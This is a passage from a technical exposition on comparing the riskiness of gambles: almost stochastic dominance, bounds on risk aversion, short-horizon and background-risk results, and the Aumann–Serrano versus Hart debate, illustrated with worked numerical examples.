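*Comparing Local Risks by Acceptance and Rejection* (Schreiber, 2012) finds that acceptance dominance is complete for assets whose price moves continuously and that investors hold only briefly, and that the Aumann–Serrano and Foster–Hart rankings coincide with it for these assets. Over a short enough time the price can hardly move, so an investor's decision depends on their absolute risk aversion at their current wealth and not on their utility far from it.

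## Leaving out agents with extreme attitudes to risk

Hart's uniform comparisons leave out agents with strange attitudes to risk. One can restrict stochastic dominance in the same way, by asking which gamble every plausible risk-averse agent would choose. If only a few implausible agents prevent agreement, ignoring them might settle the choice between most pairs of gambles on which risk-averse agents disagree.

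Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare a sure $1 with a gamble that pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. They expect everybody to choose the gamble, but stochastic dominance does not rank the pair. A debtor who owes $1 prefers the sure dollar, because it pays the debt for certain.

Exponential agents also prefer the dollar if their α is above 4.6 per dollar. An agent with an α of 4.6 would sell an even chance of winning $1,000,000 for 15 cents. Leshno and Levy concede that we will never know whether such people exist, but they don't want those people's preferences to determine what counts as agreement.

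### Allowing a small violation

The weight that an agent gives to each threshold t in the dominance test is −u″(t), and a debtor puts all the weight on one threshold. Leshno and Levy limit how uneven the weights can be. They choose a number ε between 0 and 1/2 and admit a risk-averse agent only if, over the range of possible outcomes,

largest −u″ ≤ (1/ε − 1) × smallest −u″

With ε = 0.1, no threshold can have more than nine times the weight of another. As ε approaches 0, the rule includes almost every risk-averse agent, and as it approaches 1/2, only linear and quadratic utility functions remain.

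X almost dominates Y, meaning that all the admitted agents like X at least as much, when X's average is at least as high as Y's and

area where X has the larger gap ≤ ε × total area between the graphs of the gaps

The admitted agent most inclined towards Y gives the largest permitted weight to thresholds where Y has the smaller gap and the smallest permitted weight to all others. If this agent prefers X, every other agent in the class does too.

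When the alternative to the gamble is a sure dollar, the area that counts against the gamble is about 10⁻¹⁴ of the total. Only someone who gives one threshold about a hundred trillion times as much weight as another could choose the dollar.

For Gambles A and B, the area is 7/3 where B has the smaller gap and 25/3 where A does, so A almost dominates B when ε is at least 7/32. The class of agents at ε = 7/32 is narrow, because no threshold can have more than 25/7 (about 3.6) times the weight of another. Over the outcomes of A and B, it includes exponential agents only if their α is at most 0.07, and logarithmic agents only if their wealth is above about 23.

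The area condition above corrects Leshno and Levy's original, which measured the violation between the cumulative distribution functions instead of between the gaps. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, gave a counterexample to the original. One gamble pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and another pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Under the original condition, the first almost dominates the second at ε = 1/5, so every agent whose weights differ by at most a factor of four should choose it. Tzeng and colleagues constructed an agent who puts four times as much weight on thresholds between 2.5 and 4 as elsewhere and prefers the second gamble. Under the corrected condition, the first gamble almost dominates the second only when ε is at least 3/8.

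The upper limit of 1/2 on ε is too high. When two gambles have the same average, a gamble whose violation is below 1/2 of the total is simply the one with the lower variance. With ε close to 1/2, the rule therefore ranks nearly all such pairs by variance. Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, recommend that users fix a much smaller limit in advance, such as 5%, which leaves A and B unranked again.

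The rule can also exclude agents whom most economists consider normal. Leshno and Levy use a first-order version, which limits the variation in u′ instead of u″, to defend the common advice that long-term investors should hold more shares. In their example, the violation that counts against shares shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows. But an investor with constant relative risk aversion who prefers bonds for one period prefers them for any number of periods. Leshno and Levy call such an investor extreme, though they admit that the label is rather subjective. Constant relative risk aversion is a standard model of a sensible investor, so the example doesn't show that only people with unusual preferences would reject the advice.

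The second-order rule, however, admits some extremely risk-averse agents. Quadratic utility has a constant second derivative, so it qualifies at every ε, although its absolute risk aversion can be arbitrarily high. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a different condition that can exclude extremely risk-averse utility functions.

### Setting bounds on risk aversion

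In 1977 Jack Meyer proposed restricting absolute risk aversion directly, by considering only agents for whom it is at least as high as for a chosen utility function v at every level of wealth. All these agents like X at least as much as Y exactly when v(X) second-order dominates v(Y).

This works because Pratt showed that an agent with utility u is at least as risk-averse as one with utility v exactly when u = k(v) for some increasing concave function k. The agent's average utility from X is then the average of k(v(X)). So all such agents prefer X to Y exactly when k(v(X)) has a higher average than k(v(Y)) for every increasing concave k, which is the ordinary definition of v(X) dominating v(Y).

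If v is exponential with risk aversion s, this amounts to comparing areas under the cumulative distribution functions after multiplying their heights at each amount z by e^(−sz). B's function is below A's by 1/2 between −3 and −1, above it by 3/8 between −1 and 5, and below it by 1/8 between 5 and 15. The running total is least favourable to B at 5, so B dominates for this class when

4 × (e^(3s) − e^s) ≥ 3 × (e^s − e^(−5s))

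This holds when s is at least about 0.218. Every agent whose absolute risk aversion is always at or above that level prefers B.

Caballé and Esteban prove that such a level exists for any unranked pair in which one gamble is better by the max-min criterion. The agents always disagree below this level, and above it they choose the gamble with the better worst outcome.

Agreement among exponential agents isn't enough. All those with α above 0.171 prefer B, and one with α = 0.2 values A at −0.45 and B at −0.36. But suppose another agent has the same utility up to a gain of 5, and money beyond that is worth almost nothing to them. This agent also values A at −0.45 but values B at about −0.54, and so prefers A, even though their absolute risk aversion need never be below 0.2.

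Checking exponential agents would be enough if the cumulative distribution functions of A and B crossed only once, but they cross twice. The functions for the sure dollar and the gamble on $1,000,000 cross only once, so everyone whose absolute risk aversion stays below 4.6 per dollar chooses the gamble.

Agreement on A requires a lower bound too, however low the upper bound is. A and B have the same average, so an agent whose utility is slightly curved below 5/3 and straight above it prefers B.

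| Absolute risk aversion at every outcome | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | all prefer A |
| 0.10 to 0.14 | all prefer A |
| 0.05 to 0.14 | they disagree |
| 0.20 or more | they disagree |
| 0.22 or more | all prefer B |

Combining the first two ranges ends the agreement because the combined range includes agents whose risk aversion is 0.14 at low outcomes and 0.05 at high ones. These agents become less cautious as they get richer, the pattern many economists expect, so they are hard to dismiss as extreme.

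Almost dominance at ε = 7/32 therefore favours A, and a minimum risk aversion of 0.22 favours B. Both conditions leave out agents who might be called extreme, but almost dominance leaves out the most cautious and the minimum leaves out the boldest.

Laudagé and Liebrich give an example in which they think the bold agents prevent a reasonable ranking. One lottery pays $1,000,000 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. Another pays $400,000 with probability 3/4 and loses $100,000 with probability 1/4. They consider it reasonable to prefer the first because it cannot lose money, but dominance cannot rank it above the second because the second has a higher average payoff.

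Agents agree on the first lottery only if each has an absolute risk aversion of at least about 10.9 per million dollars. An agent with exponential utility and that level of risk aversion would sell an even chance of winning $1,000,000 for about $64,000. Some people would accept that price, but many would hold out for more, and it is not absurd for them to prefer the second lottery.

### Evidence on what people will accept

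Leshno and Levy wrote that ε is "determined subjectively" and suggested estimating it by experiment. Suppose one gamble pays 9, 15, 30 or a top prize with equal chances, and another pays 5, 20, 25 or 30 with equal chances. The first has the larger gap only at thresholds between 19 and 26, so dominance does not rank it above the second, however large the top prize. The experimenter would raise the top prize until, say, 95% of subjects chose the first gamble, and then calculate the violation. Under the corrected condition, the violation is 1.8% with a top prize of 50 and about 10⁻¹¹ with a top prize of 1,000,000.

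Tzeng and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with 400 subjects in support of almost dominance. The results hardly depended on the size of the stakes. Guo and colleagues describe how to apply such results to a group. One finds the largest violation each member would tolerate, and declares dominance for the group only if every member's tolerance is above the actual violation.

Dominance can't rank some real decisions, such as whether to buy insurance at an unfair premium, because the insurance lowers the buyer's average wealth but improves their worst outcome. Huang and Tzeng (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance and the Demand for Insurance*, review how almost dominance can rank buying insurance against going without.

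*Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles* (Huang, Kan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 939,690 choices of deductible in car theft insurance. The researchers assumed that a low deductible, the more cautious option, was optimal for the policyholders who chose it, and asked how large a violation could be allowed while keeping the rule consistent with those choices.

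| Share of policyholders covered | Upper estimate of acceptable violation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0014 |
| 99% | 0.0405 |
| 95% | 0.0732 |

A rule that covers everyone in the sample allows almost no violation, so it is hardly more decisive than ordinary dominance. Even a rule that covers only 95% of them allows just a third of the 7/32 needed to rank A above B, although the comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues use a generalised version of the rule. The data also concern only one kind of purchase, and cautious choices of deductible are weak evidence of how bold people can reasonably be.

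Meyer's approach has the same problem of where to set the limit. Leshno and Levy find it more intuitive than their own, but object that it doesn't indicate what the bounds should be.

### Risk measures for a restricted set of agents

Whatever minimum risk aversion a regulator sets, the remaining agents still disagree about some pairs of gambles. Halving the stakes of A and B doubles the minimum needed for agreement from 0.218 to 0.437, and halving them again doubles it again, so no minimum is high enough for agreement on all smaller versions of A and B. Any two agents whose utility functions differ in more than scale and starting point disagree about some pair of gambles. For choices between gambles, leaving out agents therefore gives a consistent index for all gambles only when a single attitude to risk remains.

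A regulator could still look for a risk measure that respects the restricted order. Laudagé and Liebrich call these Meyer risk measures. For exponential thresholds, they describe all such measures by changing one part of Mao and Wang's formula. They replace the average loss over the worst fraction p of cases with the sure loss that the threshold agent finds as bad as those cases.

Over the worst 7/8 of cases, B's figure is 1 at every threshold, because B always loses 1. A's figure is −0.43 with a threshold of 0, 0.91 with 0.2 and 1.01 with 0.22. With a threshold of 0.22, A's figure is higher than B's at every tail fraction, as it must be once all the admitted agents prefer B.

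Laudagé and Liebrich tested such measures on simulated firms with the same kind of assets but different liabilities. A measure built from expected shortfall did not reflect the greater danger of heavy-tailed liabilities, where very large claims are more common. A Meyer measure with a positive threshold required the most capital for the firm with those liabilities.

Regulators often want a risk measure to double when a position doubles, but these measures don't always do so. Suppose the minimum risk aversion is 0.05, which leaves A and B unranked. If we multiply both gambles' stakes by five, the minimum needed for agreement falls to 0.044. All admitted agents then prefer the larger version of B, so the measure can't rate it riskier than the larger version of A. If the measure scales with the stakes, it can't rate B riskier than A at the original stakes either.

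The same argument works for any pair of gambles, so the measure never gives the higher number to the gamble with the better worst outcome. Comparing a gamble with sure amounts just above and just below its worst outcome then shows that the measure of a gamble must equal its largest possible loss. Laudagé and Liebrich find that, apart from this worst-case measure, measures that scale with the stakes typically cannot respect a threshold order.

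Expected shortfall does scale with the stakes. But when calculated over the worst 7/8 of cases, it is higher for B than for A, although every agent with a risk aversion of 0.22 or more prefers B. Laudagé and Liebrich also show that measures that reward diversification can be consistent with these orders only if risk grows at the maximal rate as the position grows, which rules out many of them.

Thresholds that aren't exponential can leave even fewer options. Laudagé and Liebrich prove that if the threshold agent's absolute risk aversion grows without limit, the worst-case measure is the only Meyer risk measure. Roughly, this is because adding a sure amount to two gambles changes their risk values equally and so can't change their order. One can therefore move any pair to a level of wealth where the threshold agent cares about almost nothing except the worst outcome, and the order there must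 hold at every level. A regulator who adopts such a threshold would have to ignore probabilities and set capital by the largest possible loss.

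## Gambles and circumstances on which all agents agree

Other results cover every risk-averse agent but restrict the gambles or the circumstances in which people choose. They start from a textbook case in which agents have exponential utility and gambles are normally distributed. Risk-averse agents with other utility functions behave like these agents when the investment period is short enough.

### Four decisions about a normal gamble

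If a gamble is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an exponential agent finds it as good as a sure change in wealth of

worth = μ − ασ²/2

Heller and Schreiber use this formula to solve four decision problems. The risk premium is ασ²/2. The agent accepts the gamble if its worth is positive, that is, if α is below 2μ/σ². If the agent can choose how many units to take, x units are worth xμ − αx²σ²/2, which is highest at x = μ/(ασ²). Putting this x back into the formula gives μ²/(2ασ²), which is what the opportunity to invest is worth to an agent who will choose the best amount.

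The table shows the answers of an agent with α = 0.1 for two normal gambles. M has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, like Gamble A, and N has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Decision | M | N | Matching index | Index of M | Index of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | 0.8 | 5 | standard deviation | 4 | 10 |
| Accept or reject | accept | reject | variance / mean | 16 | 33.3 |
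| Number of units to take | 0.625 | 0.3 | variance / mean | 16 | 33.3 |
| Worth of the opportunity | 0.31 | 0.45 | standard deviation / mean | 4 | 3.33 |

N is riskier for the first three decisions, but M is riskier for the fourth. The agent rejects N at full size, yet would pay more for the right to buy any amount of N than for the same right over M. Taking 0.3 units of N gives an average of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 3, which this agent prefers to any amount of M. The agent can scale down a gamble that is too large, so the index for the fourth decision doesn't change when the stakes double.

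Other exponential agents give different answers but, for each decision, put the gambles in the same order. Three of the four formulas multiply a number that depends only on the agent by one that depends only on the gamble, so changing α rescales every gamble's score by the same factor. To accept or reject a gamble, the agent compares α with a cut-off that depends only on the gamble. The Aumann–Serrano index, which for normal gambles is half of the variance divided by the mean, gives the right order for the second and third decisions but not for the other two.

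Heller and Schreiber say that the variance divided by the mean is consistent with decisions to accept or reject in this case. By their own definition it is only weakly consistent, because an agent with α = 0.2 rejects both M and N even though their index values differ.

### Choosing between two gambles

Even in this case, no index is consistent with every agent's simplest decision, which of two gambles to take. An agent chooses the gamble with the higher worth, which is 1 − 8α for M and 3 − 50α for N. An agent with α = 0.04 finds M worth 0.68 and N worth 1, and chooses N. An agent with α = 0.05 finds M worth 0.6 and N worth 0.5, and chooses M.

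The worth is the mean minus a term that depends on both the agent and the gamble. Raising α lowers the worth of a high-variance gamble more than that of a low-variance one, so it can change their order. Heller and Schreiber call this a failure of separability, since the formula can't be rearranged into one part for the agent and another for the gamble.

The agents agree when the two gambles have equal means, because they then compare only the variances. For normal gambles, second-order dominance already implies this agreement.

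### Short investments

Heller and Schreiber's main theorem replaces exponential agents with all risk-averse agents whose utility functions are smooth, and normal gambles with short investments in assets whose prices move continuously. They model the change in price, g, by the equation

dg = μ dt + σ dW

Here μ is the drift, σ is the volatility, and dW is the random movement of a Wiener process, which models continuous random motion. Over a short time t, the price changes by about μt on average, with a variance of about σ²t. The drift and volatility may vary continuously and at random. The class includes geometric Brownian motion, which is the usual model of share prices, and some common models of interest rates.

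By the theorem, all risk-averse agents rank such assets the same way over short periods. The standard deviation ranks them by risk premium, the variance divided by the mean ranks them by the amount invested, and the standard deviation divided by the mean ranks them by the value of the opportunity. These are the same indices as for exponential agents and normal gambles, calculated from the initial drift and volatility.

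The reason is that a short investment can change wealth only a little, so a Taylor expansion describes the agent's utility accurately:

u(w + g) ≈ u(w) + u′(w) × g + ½ u″(w) × g²

A typical price change over time t is about the size of σ√t. The average of g² therefore shrinks in proportion to t, but the averages of g³ and higher powers shrink faster and eventually stop mattering. Taking the average of both sides and dividing by u′(w) gives the agent's gain in terms of money:

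worth ≈ t × (μ − r(w) × σ²/2)

where r(w) is the agent's absolute risk aversion at current wealth. This is the exponential agent's formula with r(w) in place of α, multiplied by t. The rest of the agent's utility function has dropped out, and so has everything about the asset except its drift and volatility.

By the same reasoning, the risk premium is about t × r(w) × σ²/2. The best number of units is about μ/(r(w) × σ²), which doesn't depend on t, and the opportunity is worth about t × μ²/(2 × r(w) × σ²). Only the factor r(w) differs between agents, so they all rank the assets in the same order.

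Suppose two assets each have a drift of 1 a year, and their variances are 16 and 28 a year, the same as those of Gambles A and B. The logarithmic agent with a wealth of 7 accepted B and refused A. For short investments, this agent accepts an asset only if r(w) is below 2μ/σ², which is 0.125 for the first asset and 0.071 for the second. Here r(w) is 1/7, or 0.143, so the agent refuses both. With a wealth of 10 they accept only the first, and with a wealth of 15 they accept both. No agent accepts only the second, because its cut-off is lower.

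Shortening an investment is different from cutting its stakes. If we divide the stakes of A by ten, the mean falls to a tenth but the variance falls to a hundredth, so almost everyone accepts. If we shorten the investment instead, the mean and the variance fall in the same proportion, and cautious agents still refuse.

Cutting the stakes does help agents agree when two gambles have the same average, because the choice then depends on the variances. The exponential agent with α = 1 prefers B to A, but prefers a sixth of A to a sixth of B. The logarithmic agent with a wealth of 7 also prefers A once we cut both stakes by 30%.

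### How far the theorem reaches

For each agent and pair of assets, the index gives the right order over any period shorter than some limit. That limit may be extremely short, and the theorem does not provide one that works for every agent. Suppose an agent's risk aversion is 0.1 at current wealth but rises to 10 once wealth has changed by 0.01. The first asset's price typically moves by about 0.25 in a day, so this agent acts like someone with a risk aversion of 0.1 only over a few minutes or less. Over a pension fund's yearly reporting period, some risk-averse agents may still disagree with the index.

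The theorem also provides no index for choosing between two assets. If the drifts are 1 and 3 and the standard deviations are 4 and 10, each agent compares 1 − 8r(w) with 3 − 50r(w), and the agents disagree, as they did about M and N.

Robert Merton had reached a similar conclusion about portfolios. Heller and Schreiber credit him with showing that, when prices follow a continuous process with log-normal values, mean-variance preferences describe the best portfolios of all risk-averse investors. Their own theorem covers more decisions and more kinds of price movement, but its investors can't trade continuously as Merton's can. They make a single decision at the start and care about their wealth at one later time.

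Heller and Schreiber also prove a version for percentage returns, in which relative risk aversion replaces absolute risk aversion and the drift in excess of the risk-free interest rate replaces the mean. They find that the possible conflict between absolute and relative riskiness disappears for short investments.

### Why jumps bring the disagreement back

The theorem fails if prices can jump. Heller and Schreiber consider an asset whose price stays constant until a random moment, then jumps by an amount drawn from some gamble.

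Suppose one such asset jumps by the outcome of A and another by the outcome of B, each once a year on average. Over one trading day, the chance of a jump is about 0.4%, and the chance of two is about 0.0008%. Holding the first asset for a day is therefore almost the same as playing A with probability 0.4% and otherwise doing nothing.

Diluting a gamble in this way doesn't change whether anybody accepts it. The exponential agent with α = 0.12 accepts the first asset and refuses the second, and the logarithmic agent with a wealth of 7 does the opposite. Shortening the period makes the jump rarer but no smaller, so each agent's utility far from current wealth still matters. In the Taylor expansion, the averages of g², g³ and all higher powers now shrink in proportion to t, so none becomes negligible relative to the others.

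This restriction is serious in practice because the risks that most worry regulators often arrive as jumps, such as a borrower's default or a share price opening far below the previous day's close. The theorem covers a portfolio's ordinary daily movements much better than these events.

### Accepting, rejecting and small gambles

Over short periods, accept-or-reject decisions still admit only weak consistency, because a cautious agent may refuse both of two assets that the index ranks.

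Schreiber's result that acceptance dominance ranks all assets of this kind rests on a simple cut-off. An agent accepts a short investment if 1/r(w) is above

local riskiness = σ²/(2μ)

and rejects it if 1/r(w) is below that number. For any two assets with different local riskiness, some agents therefore accept only the less risky one, and none accept only the riskier. The two assets with variances of 16 and 28 have local riskiness of 8 and 14. The Aumann–Serrano index and the Foster–Hart measure both approach these numbers as the period gets shorter.

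Schreiber also derives this index from Aumann and Serrano's scaling axiom and a duality axiom like theirs. Schreiber's duality axiom can compare agents by their risk aversion at current wealth alone, so unlike Aumann and Serrano's, it applies to any two agents whose current risk aversion differs.

*Consistent Indices* (Shorrer 2014) studies gambles whose possible gains and losses are all small, rather than investments that last a short time. Shorrer calls an index locally consistent if every agent has a cut-off and accepts small gambles clearly below it and rejects small gambles clearly above it. The Aumann–Serrano index and the Foster–Hart measure are both locally consistent. They never differ by more than the gamble's largest gain or loss, so they are nearly equal for small gambles.

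However, infinitely many other indices meet it too. For any positive number a, Shorrer's proof uses the index

Foster–Hart + a × |Foster–Hart − Aumann–Serrano|

The second term is nearly zero for small gambles, but it can reverse a ranking for large ones. By this index, gamble A is riskier than B when a is below about 0.46 and less risky when a is above it.

Some of these indices are unreasonable. With a = 1, a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.73 and otherwise loses 1 scores about 1.5. Increasing that probability to 0.999 raises the score to about 1.9, although everyone who likes money would prefer the improved gamble.

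Shorrer then adds a condition about large gambles, a version of Aumann and Serrano's duality axiom in which the index itself determines which agents are more averse to risk. The Foster–Hart measure violates this condition because it rates A as riskier than B, just as expected shortfall over the worst half of cases violated the original axiom. If doubling the stakes must also multiply the index by a fixed factor above 1, the only indices that qualify are the Aumann–Serrano index, its positive powers, and multiples of these.

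Heller and Schreiber therefore treat their theorem as a necessary condition. A plausible index for one of the four decisions should approach the matching formula as the period gets shorter. This condition does not determine the order of A and B, because universal agreement about small, continuous risks is compatible with either order.

### Adding the same noise to both gambles

Someone choosing between gambles A and B is usually also uncertain about other things, such as their job, their health and the price of their house. Economists call this background risk. If Z is the background risk, the choice is between A + Z and B + Z.

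Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if two gambles have the same average but different variances, some independent background risk Z can be added to both so that the lower-variance gamble second-order dominates the other. Because A has the lower variance, every risk-averse agent whose average utility is finite chooses A once such a risk is added. Adding any further independent risk doesn't change this agreement.

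Debtors, who care only about how much of a debt they can pay, show why this happens. If a debtor owes t and the noise comes out at z, the gamble has to cover the remaining t − z. Averaging over the noise gives

gap(A + Z, t) = average of gap(A, t − Z)

The noise therefore replaces the debtor's single threshold with a range of thresholds. The area between the graphs of the gaps is 7/3 where B has the smaller gap and 25/3 where A does. If the noise spreads the threshold almost evenly over all the gambles' outcomes, every debtor prefers A, because the area where A has the smaller gap is larger. When the gambles' averages are equal, the larger area is always where the gamble with the lower variance has the smaller gap.

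Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/λ), makes every debtor prefer A if λ is at least 5.85. When the threshold rises by 1, its weight under this noise falls by at most a factor of e^(1/λ). The weights of an exponential agent with α = 1/λ fall by exactly that factor, so no debtor facing the noise puts relatively more weight on low thresholds than this agent does. Exponential agents prefer A whenever α is below 0.171, and 1/5.85 is just under 0.171. At λ = 5.85, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8.3, only about one and a half times that of B.

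Pomatto and colleagues prove a stronger result for gambles with different averages. Adding some independent noise to both gambles makes the one with the higher average first-order dominate the other, so everyone who likes money prefers it, whether or not they are risk-averse. For example, the gamble that loses 0.1 or gains 2 with equal chances averages 0.95, slightly less than A. When Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 211 is added to both, everyone who likes money prefers A, despite its possible loss of 3.

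For a finite list of gambles, one can add together the background risks that make all risk-averse agents agree on each pair. Facing the combined risk, every risk-averse agent ranks the whole list by average, and by lower variance when averages are equal. A single index can then match their choices from the list, but it mostly measures how low a gamble's average is. The agents agree because the background risk is so large that the gambles' own risk hardly matters to them.

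### What the noise must look like

Adding bounded or normal noise Z to gambles A and B isn't enough to make every agent prefer A. If Z has a lowest possible value, the worst outcome of A + Z is 2 below that of B + Z, so a sufficiently cautious agent still prefers B.

Normal noise has no lowest value, but its tails are too thin. Independent noise Z multiplies an exponential agent's average of e^(−αg) by the average of e^(−αZ), which is the same for both gambles.

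If this factor is finite, the agent's preference stays the same. Exponential agents with α above 0.171 prefer B, so A can dominate only if the factor is infinite for all of them. Laplace noise meets this condition when λ is at least 5.85, and normal noise never does.

Normal noise still comes close to making every debtor prefer A. If its standard deviation is 20, every debtor with a threshold above about −53 prefers A, and the noise falls below −53 less than 0.4% of the time. Pomatto and colleagues show that the noise in their theorems can be normal with probability as close to 1 as we like, as long as an additional thick-tailed component appears the rest of the time.

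Because the average is infinite, exponential agents value both A + Z and B + Z at minus infinity, so they no longer prefer one to the other. Logarithmic agents cannot evaluate the totals, because the noise may make their wealth negative. The agreement therefore excludes the two kinds of agent who have disagreed about A and B most often so far.

Pomatto and colleagues respond by considering only utility functions that grow or fall no faster than some polynomial. Any utility function matches one of these over any finite range of wealth, however wide, so no observed choice could show that someone's utility function is outside this class. For example, an agent could have a risk aversion of 1 down to a loss of a billion and constant marginal utility beyond that.

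This agent would prefer B without the noise and A with it. The noise makes very large losses possible, and an agent this cautious cares about almost nothing else. With Laplace noise and λ = 10, adding a gamble X multiplies the probability of any very large loss by the average of e^(−X/10). This factor is 0.978 for A and 0.995 for B, so A reduces the chance of a very large loss by 2.2% and B by 0.5%.

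Pomatto and colleagues also use their theorem to characterise rules that assign every gamble a sure amount. Suppose a rule values a sure amount at itself, never values a mean-preserving spread of a gamble above the original, and values the sum of two independent gambles at the sum of their values. If A + Z dominates B + Z, where Z is independent of A and B, the value of Z cancels and A is worth at least as much as B. Pomatto and colleagues show that any such rule must value a gamble at its mean minus k times its variance, for some k ≥ 0.

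An exponential agent's valuation also adds up across independent gambles, and with α = 1 it ranks B above A. The only reason the theorem doesn't apply to it is that it is infinite for some gambles with thick tails. The result also supports variance less than it seems to, because mean-variance rules can contradict first-order dominance. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if the rule must also respect first-order dominance, the average is the only one left.

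### Realistic background risk

The first construction used a large background risk, with a standard deviation of $3,525, to make everyone accept an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $12. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) gives a much weaker condition. It measures the thickness of the background risk's left tail by its "exponential size", the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which the density rises. For a Laplace distribution, this is the scale parameter λ.

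Their theorem states that if a gamble's Aumann–Serrano index is no higher than the exponential size of the background risk, accepting the gamble first-order dominates refusing it. With Laplace noise of scale λ, accepting a gamble X multiplies the chance of a very large loss by the average of e^(−X/λ), which is at most 1 exactly when the index is at most λ. Mu and colleagues show that the bound is tight. The bet on $10 against $12 has an index of about $60, so Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about $85 is enough for accepting it to dominate refusing it.

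With Laplace background risk, everyone who likes money accepts A once the background risk's standard deviation reaches about 10.8, and B once it reaches about 13.0. The Aumann–Serrano index therefore measures how much background risk it takes for all of them to accept a gamble. This interpretation doesn't require anyone to be risk-averse.

The table gives Mu and colleagues' figures for three bets with equal chances of losing and gaining.

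| Bet | Laplace noise | Logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 or gain $11 | $156 | $200 |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 |
| Lose $500 or gain $550 | $7,784 | $9,983 |

Each figure is a standard deviation of background risk that makes accepting the gamble the dominant choice. These amounts are realistic. Mu and colleagues estimate that someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund faces background risk with a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

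Yet people often refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey by Barberis, Huang and Thaler in which 71% of respondents turned down a hypothetical bet on losing $500 or gaining $550. The respondents were clients of an American bank, and their median wealth was above $10 million. No theory can explain these refusals if it assumes that people take account of their background risk and prefer a higher chance of more money. Mu and colleagues conclude that the clients considered the bet separately from their other risks, which is known as "narrow framing".

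The theorem requires wealth to have an unbounded tail, which may be unrealistic because real losses have a limit. Mu and colleagues therefore also consider people whose wealth cannot fall below some floor, for example because of bankruptcy protection. The shape of the tail then no longer matters. If the floor is zero and wealth is normally distributed with a mean of $100,000, a standard deviation of $3,318 is enough for everybody to accept the bet on $10 against $11.

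With a floor, however, agents no longer all agree about A and B. The floor raises the average of each total by its average shortfall below the floor. If A + Z dominates B + Z without the floor, B + Z has the larger average shortfall, so the floor gives it the higher average. Agents who are almost indifferent to risk then choose B.

Background risk must also be independent of the gamble. This assumption is reasonable for a bet in a survey but doubtful for a pension fund, whose investments tend to lose value in the same recessions that put its members out of work. Even where independence holds, people who frame narrowly will still disagree about A and B. An index based on this agreement would match the choices they would make if they considered all their risks together, which may differ from their actual choices.

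## Which decision the index is meant to guide

Economists who propose different risk indices disagree about what a person is deciding when they consult an index, not about the arithmetic. The person could be deciding whether to take a gamble, which of two gambles to choose, or how much of one to hold. Across Heller and Schreiber's four decision problems, the ranking of two normal gambles can reverse from one decision to the next. The ranking of Gambles A and B also reverses, and for decisions about how much to hold, so does the ranking of A and A′, even though all risk-averse agents rank those two alike.

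### Riskiness and desirability

To show that the riskier gamble can be the more attractive one, Aumann and Serrano describe an agent who accepts B and rejects A, although their index is higher for B. The agent starts with a wealth of zero and has utility u(x) = min(2x, x), so each unit lost counts twice as much as each unit gained. The average utilities are

A: (−6 + 5) / 2 = −0.5

B: (7 × (−2) + 15) / 8 = +0.125

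The example does not depend on the kink at zero. Aumann and Serrano note that smoothing it has little effect on the example, and the logarithmic agent with a wealth of 7 makes the same two decisions without a kink.

If such agents exist, the index is "objective" only in the sense that each gamble's number is the same for everyone, not in the sense that everyone avoids the gamble with the higher number. The index predicts which gambles exponential agents reject, but not which ones the kinked agent rejects.

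Aumann and Serrano compare their index to the Gini index of inequality and the difficulty ratings of ski runs, which also reduce something complicated to one number. A skier may prefer a difficult run and still agree that it is difficult. The comparison is imperfect because the kinked agent, besides enjoying B's opportunities, is willing to face B's losses but not A's.

Other agents count losses k times as heavily as gains, measured from their current wealth. They accept A when k is below 5/3 and B when k is below 15/7, so every agent that accepts A also accepts B. The average loss divided by the average gain could serve as an index for these agents. It is 0.60 for A and 0.47 for B, which ranks B as less risky. The exponential agents also never contradict one another about which gamble to accept, but they rank A as less risky.

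Aumann and Serrano can reply that the loss-to-gain ratio violates duality, as does any index that makes A riskier than B. They can also point out that the kink in their own agent's utility function stays at a wealth of zero, so the agent accepts A as well once their wealth exceeds 1. If the kink moved with the agent's wealth, extra wealth would not change the agent's choice, but the agent would no longer have the fixed utility function of wealth that expected utility theory requires.

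An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could offer A and B separately, for real stakes, to people at several levels of wealth, and look at those who accept exactly one. If most of them accept A, the Aumann–Serrano index describes the risk that people avoid. If most accept B, and keep doing so as they get richer, the ratio of losses to gains describes it better. Someone who thinks an index must match choices might be persuaded otherwise by the fact that a cap on riskiness only excludes gambles, leaving people free to choose among the permitted ones by whatever else they care about.

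### Does a preference between two rejected gambles matter?

Every exponential agent who prefers B to A would reject both gambles, and Hart doubts that such a preference matters. If it doesn't, exponential agents have no disagreement that matters about A and B, and one of Aumann and Serrano's two arguments that the riskier gamble can be more desirable fails.

Hart's argument removes only disagreements among agents who refuse both gambles. The logarithmic agent with wealth 7 accepts B, so this agent's preference for B over A affects what they do. Agents who accept both gambles can also choose the riskier one, as the exponential agent with α = 0.04 did with the normal gambles M and N.

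The argument also depends on refusal being free. An exponential agent with α = 0.2 values A at −0.45 and B at −0.36, and rejects both if they can keep their current wealth. If they already held one of the gambles and had to pay 0.4 to get rid of it, they would pay if it were A but keep it if it were B. Their preference between two unwanted gambles would then determine their choice.

Insurance is a common case. The driver in the car rental example must either pay the premium or bear the risk, so Aumann and Serrano measure the gamble of declining insurance relative to the driver's wealth after paying the premium. Pension funds are in a similar position because they have to invest their money in something.

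Hart's argument should therefore persuade anyone whose decisions include the option to refuse at no cost. But anyone who accepts it should reconsider it when every option is risky or costly.

### Sure gains and the starting point

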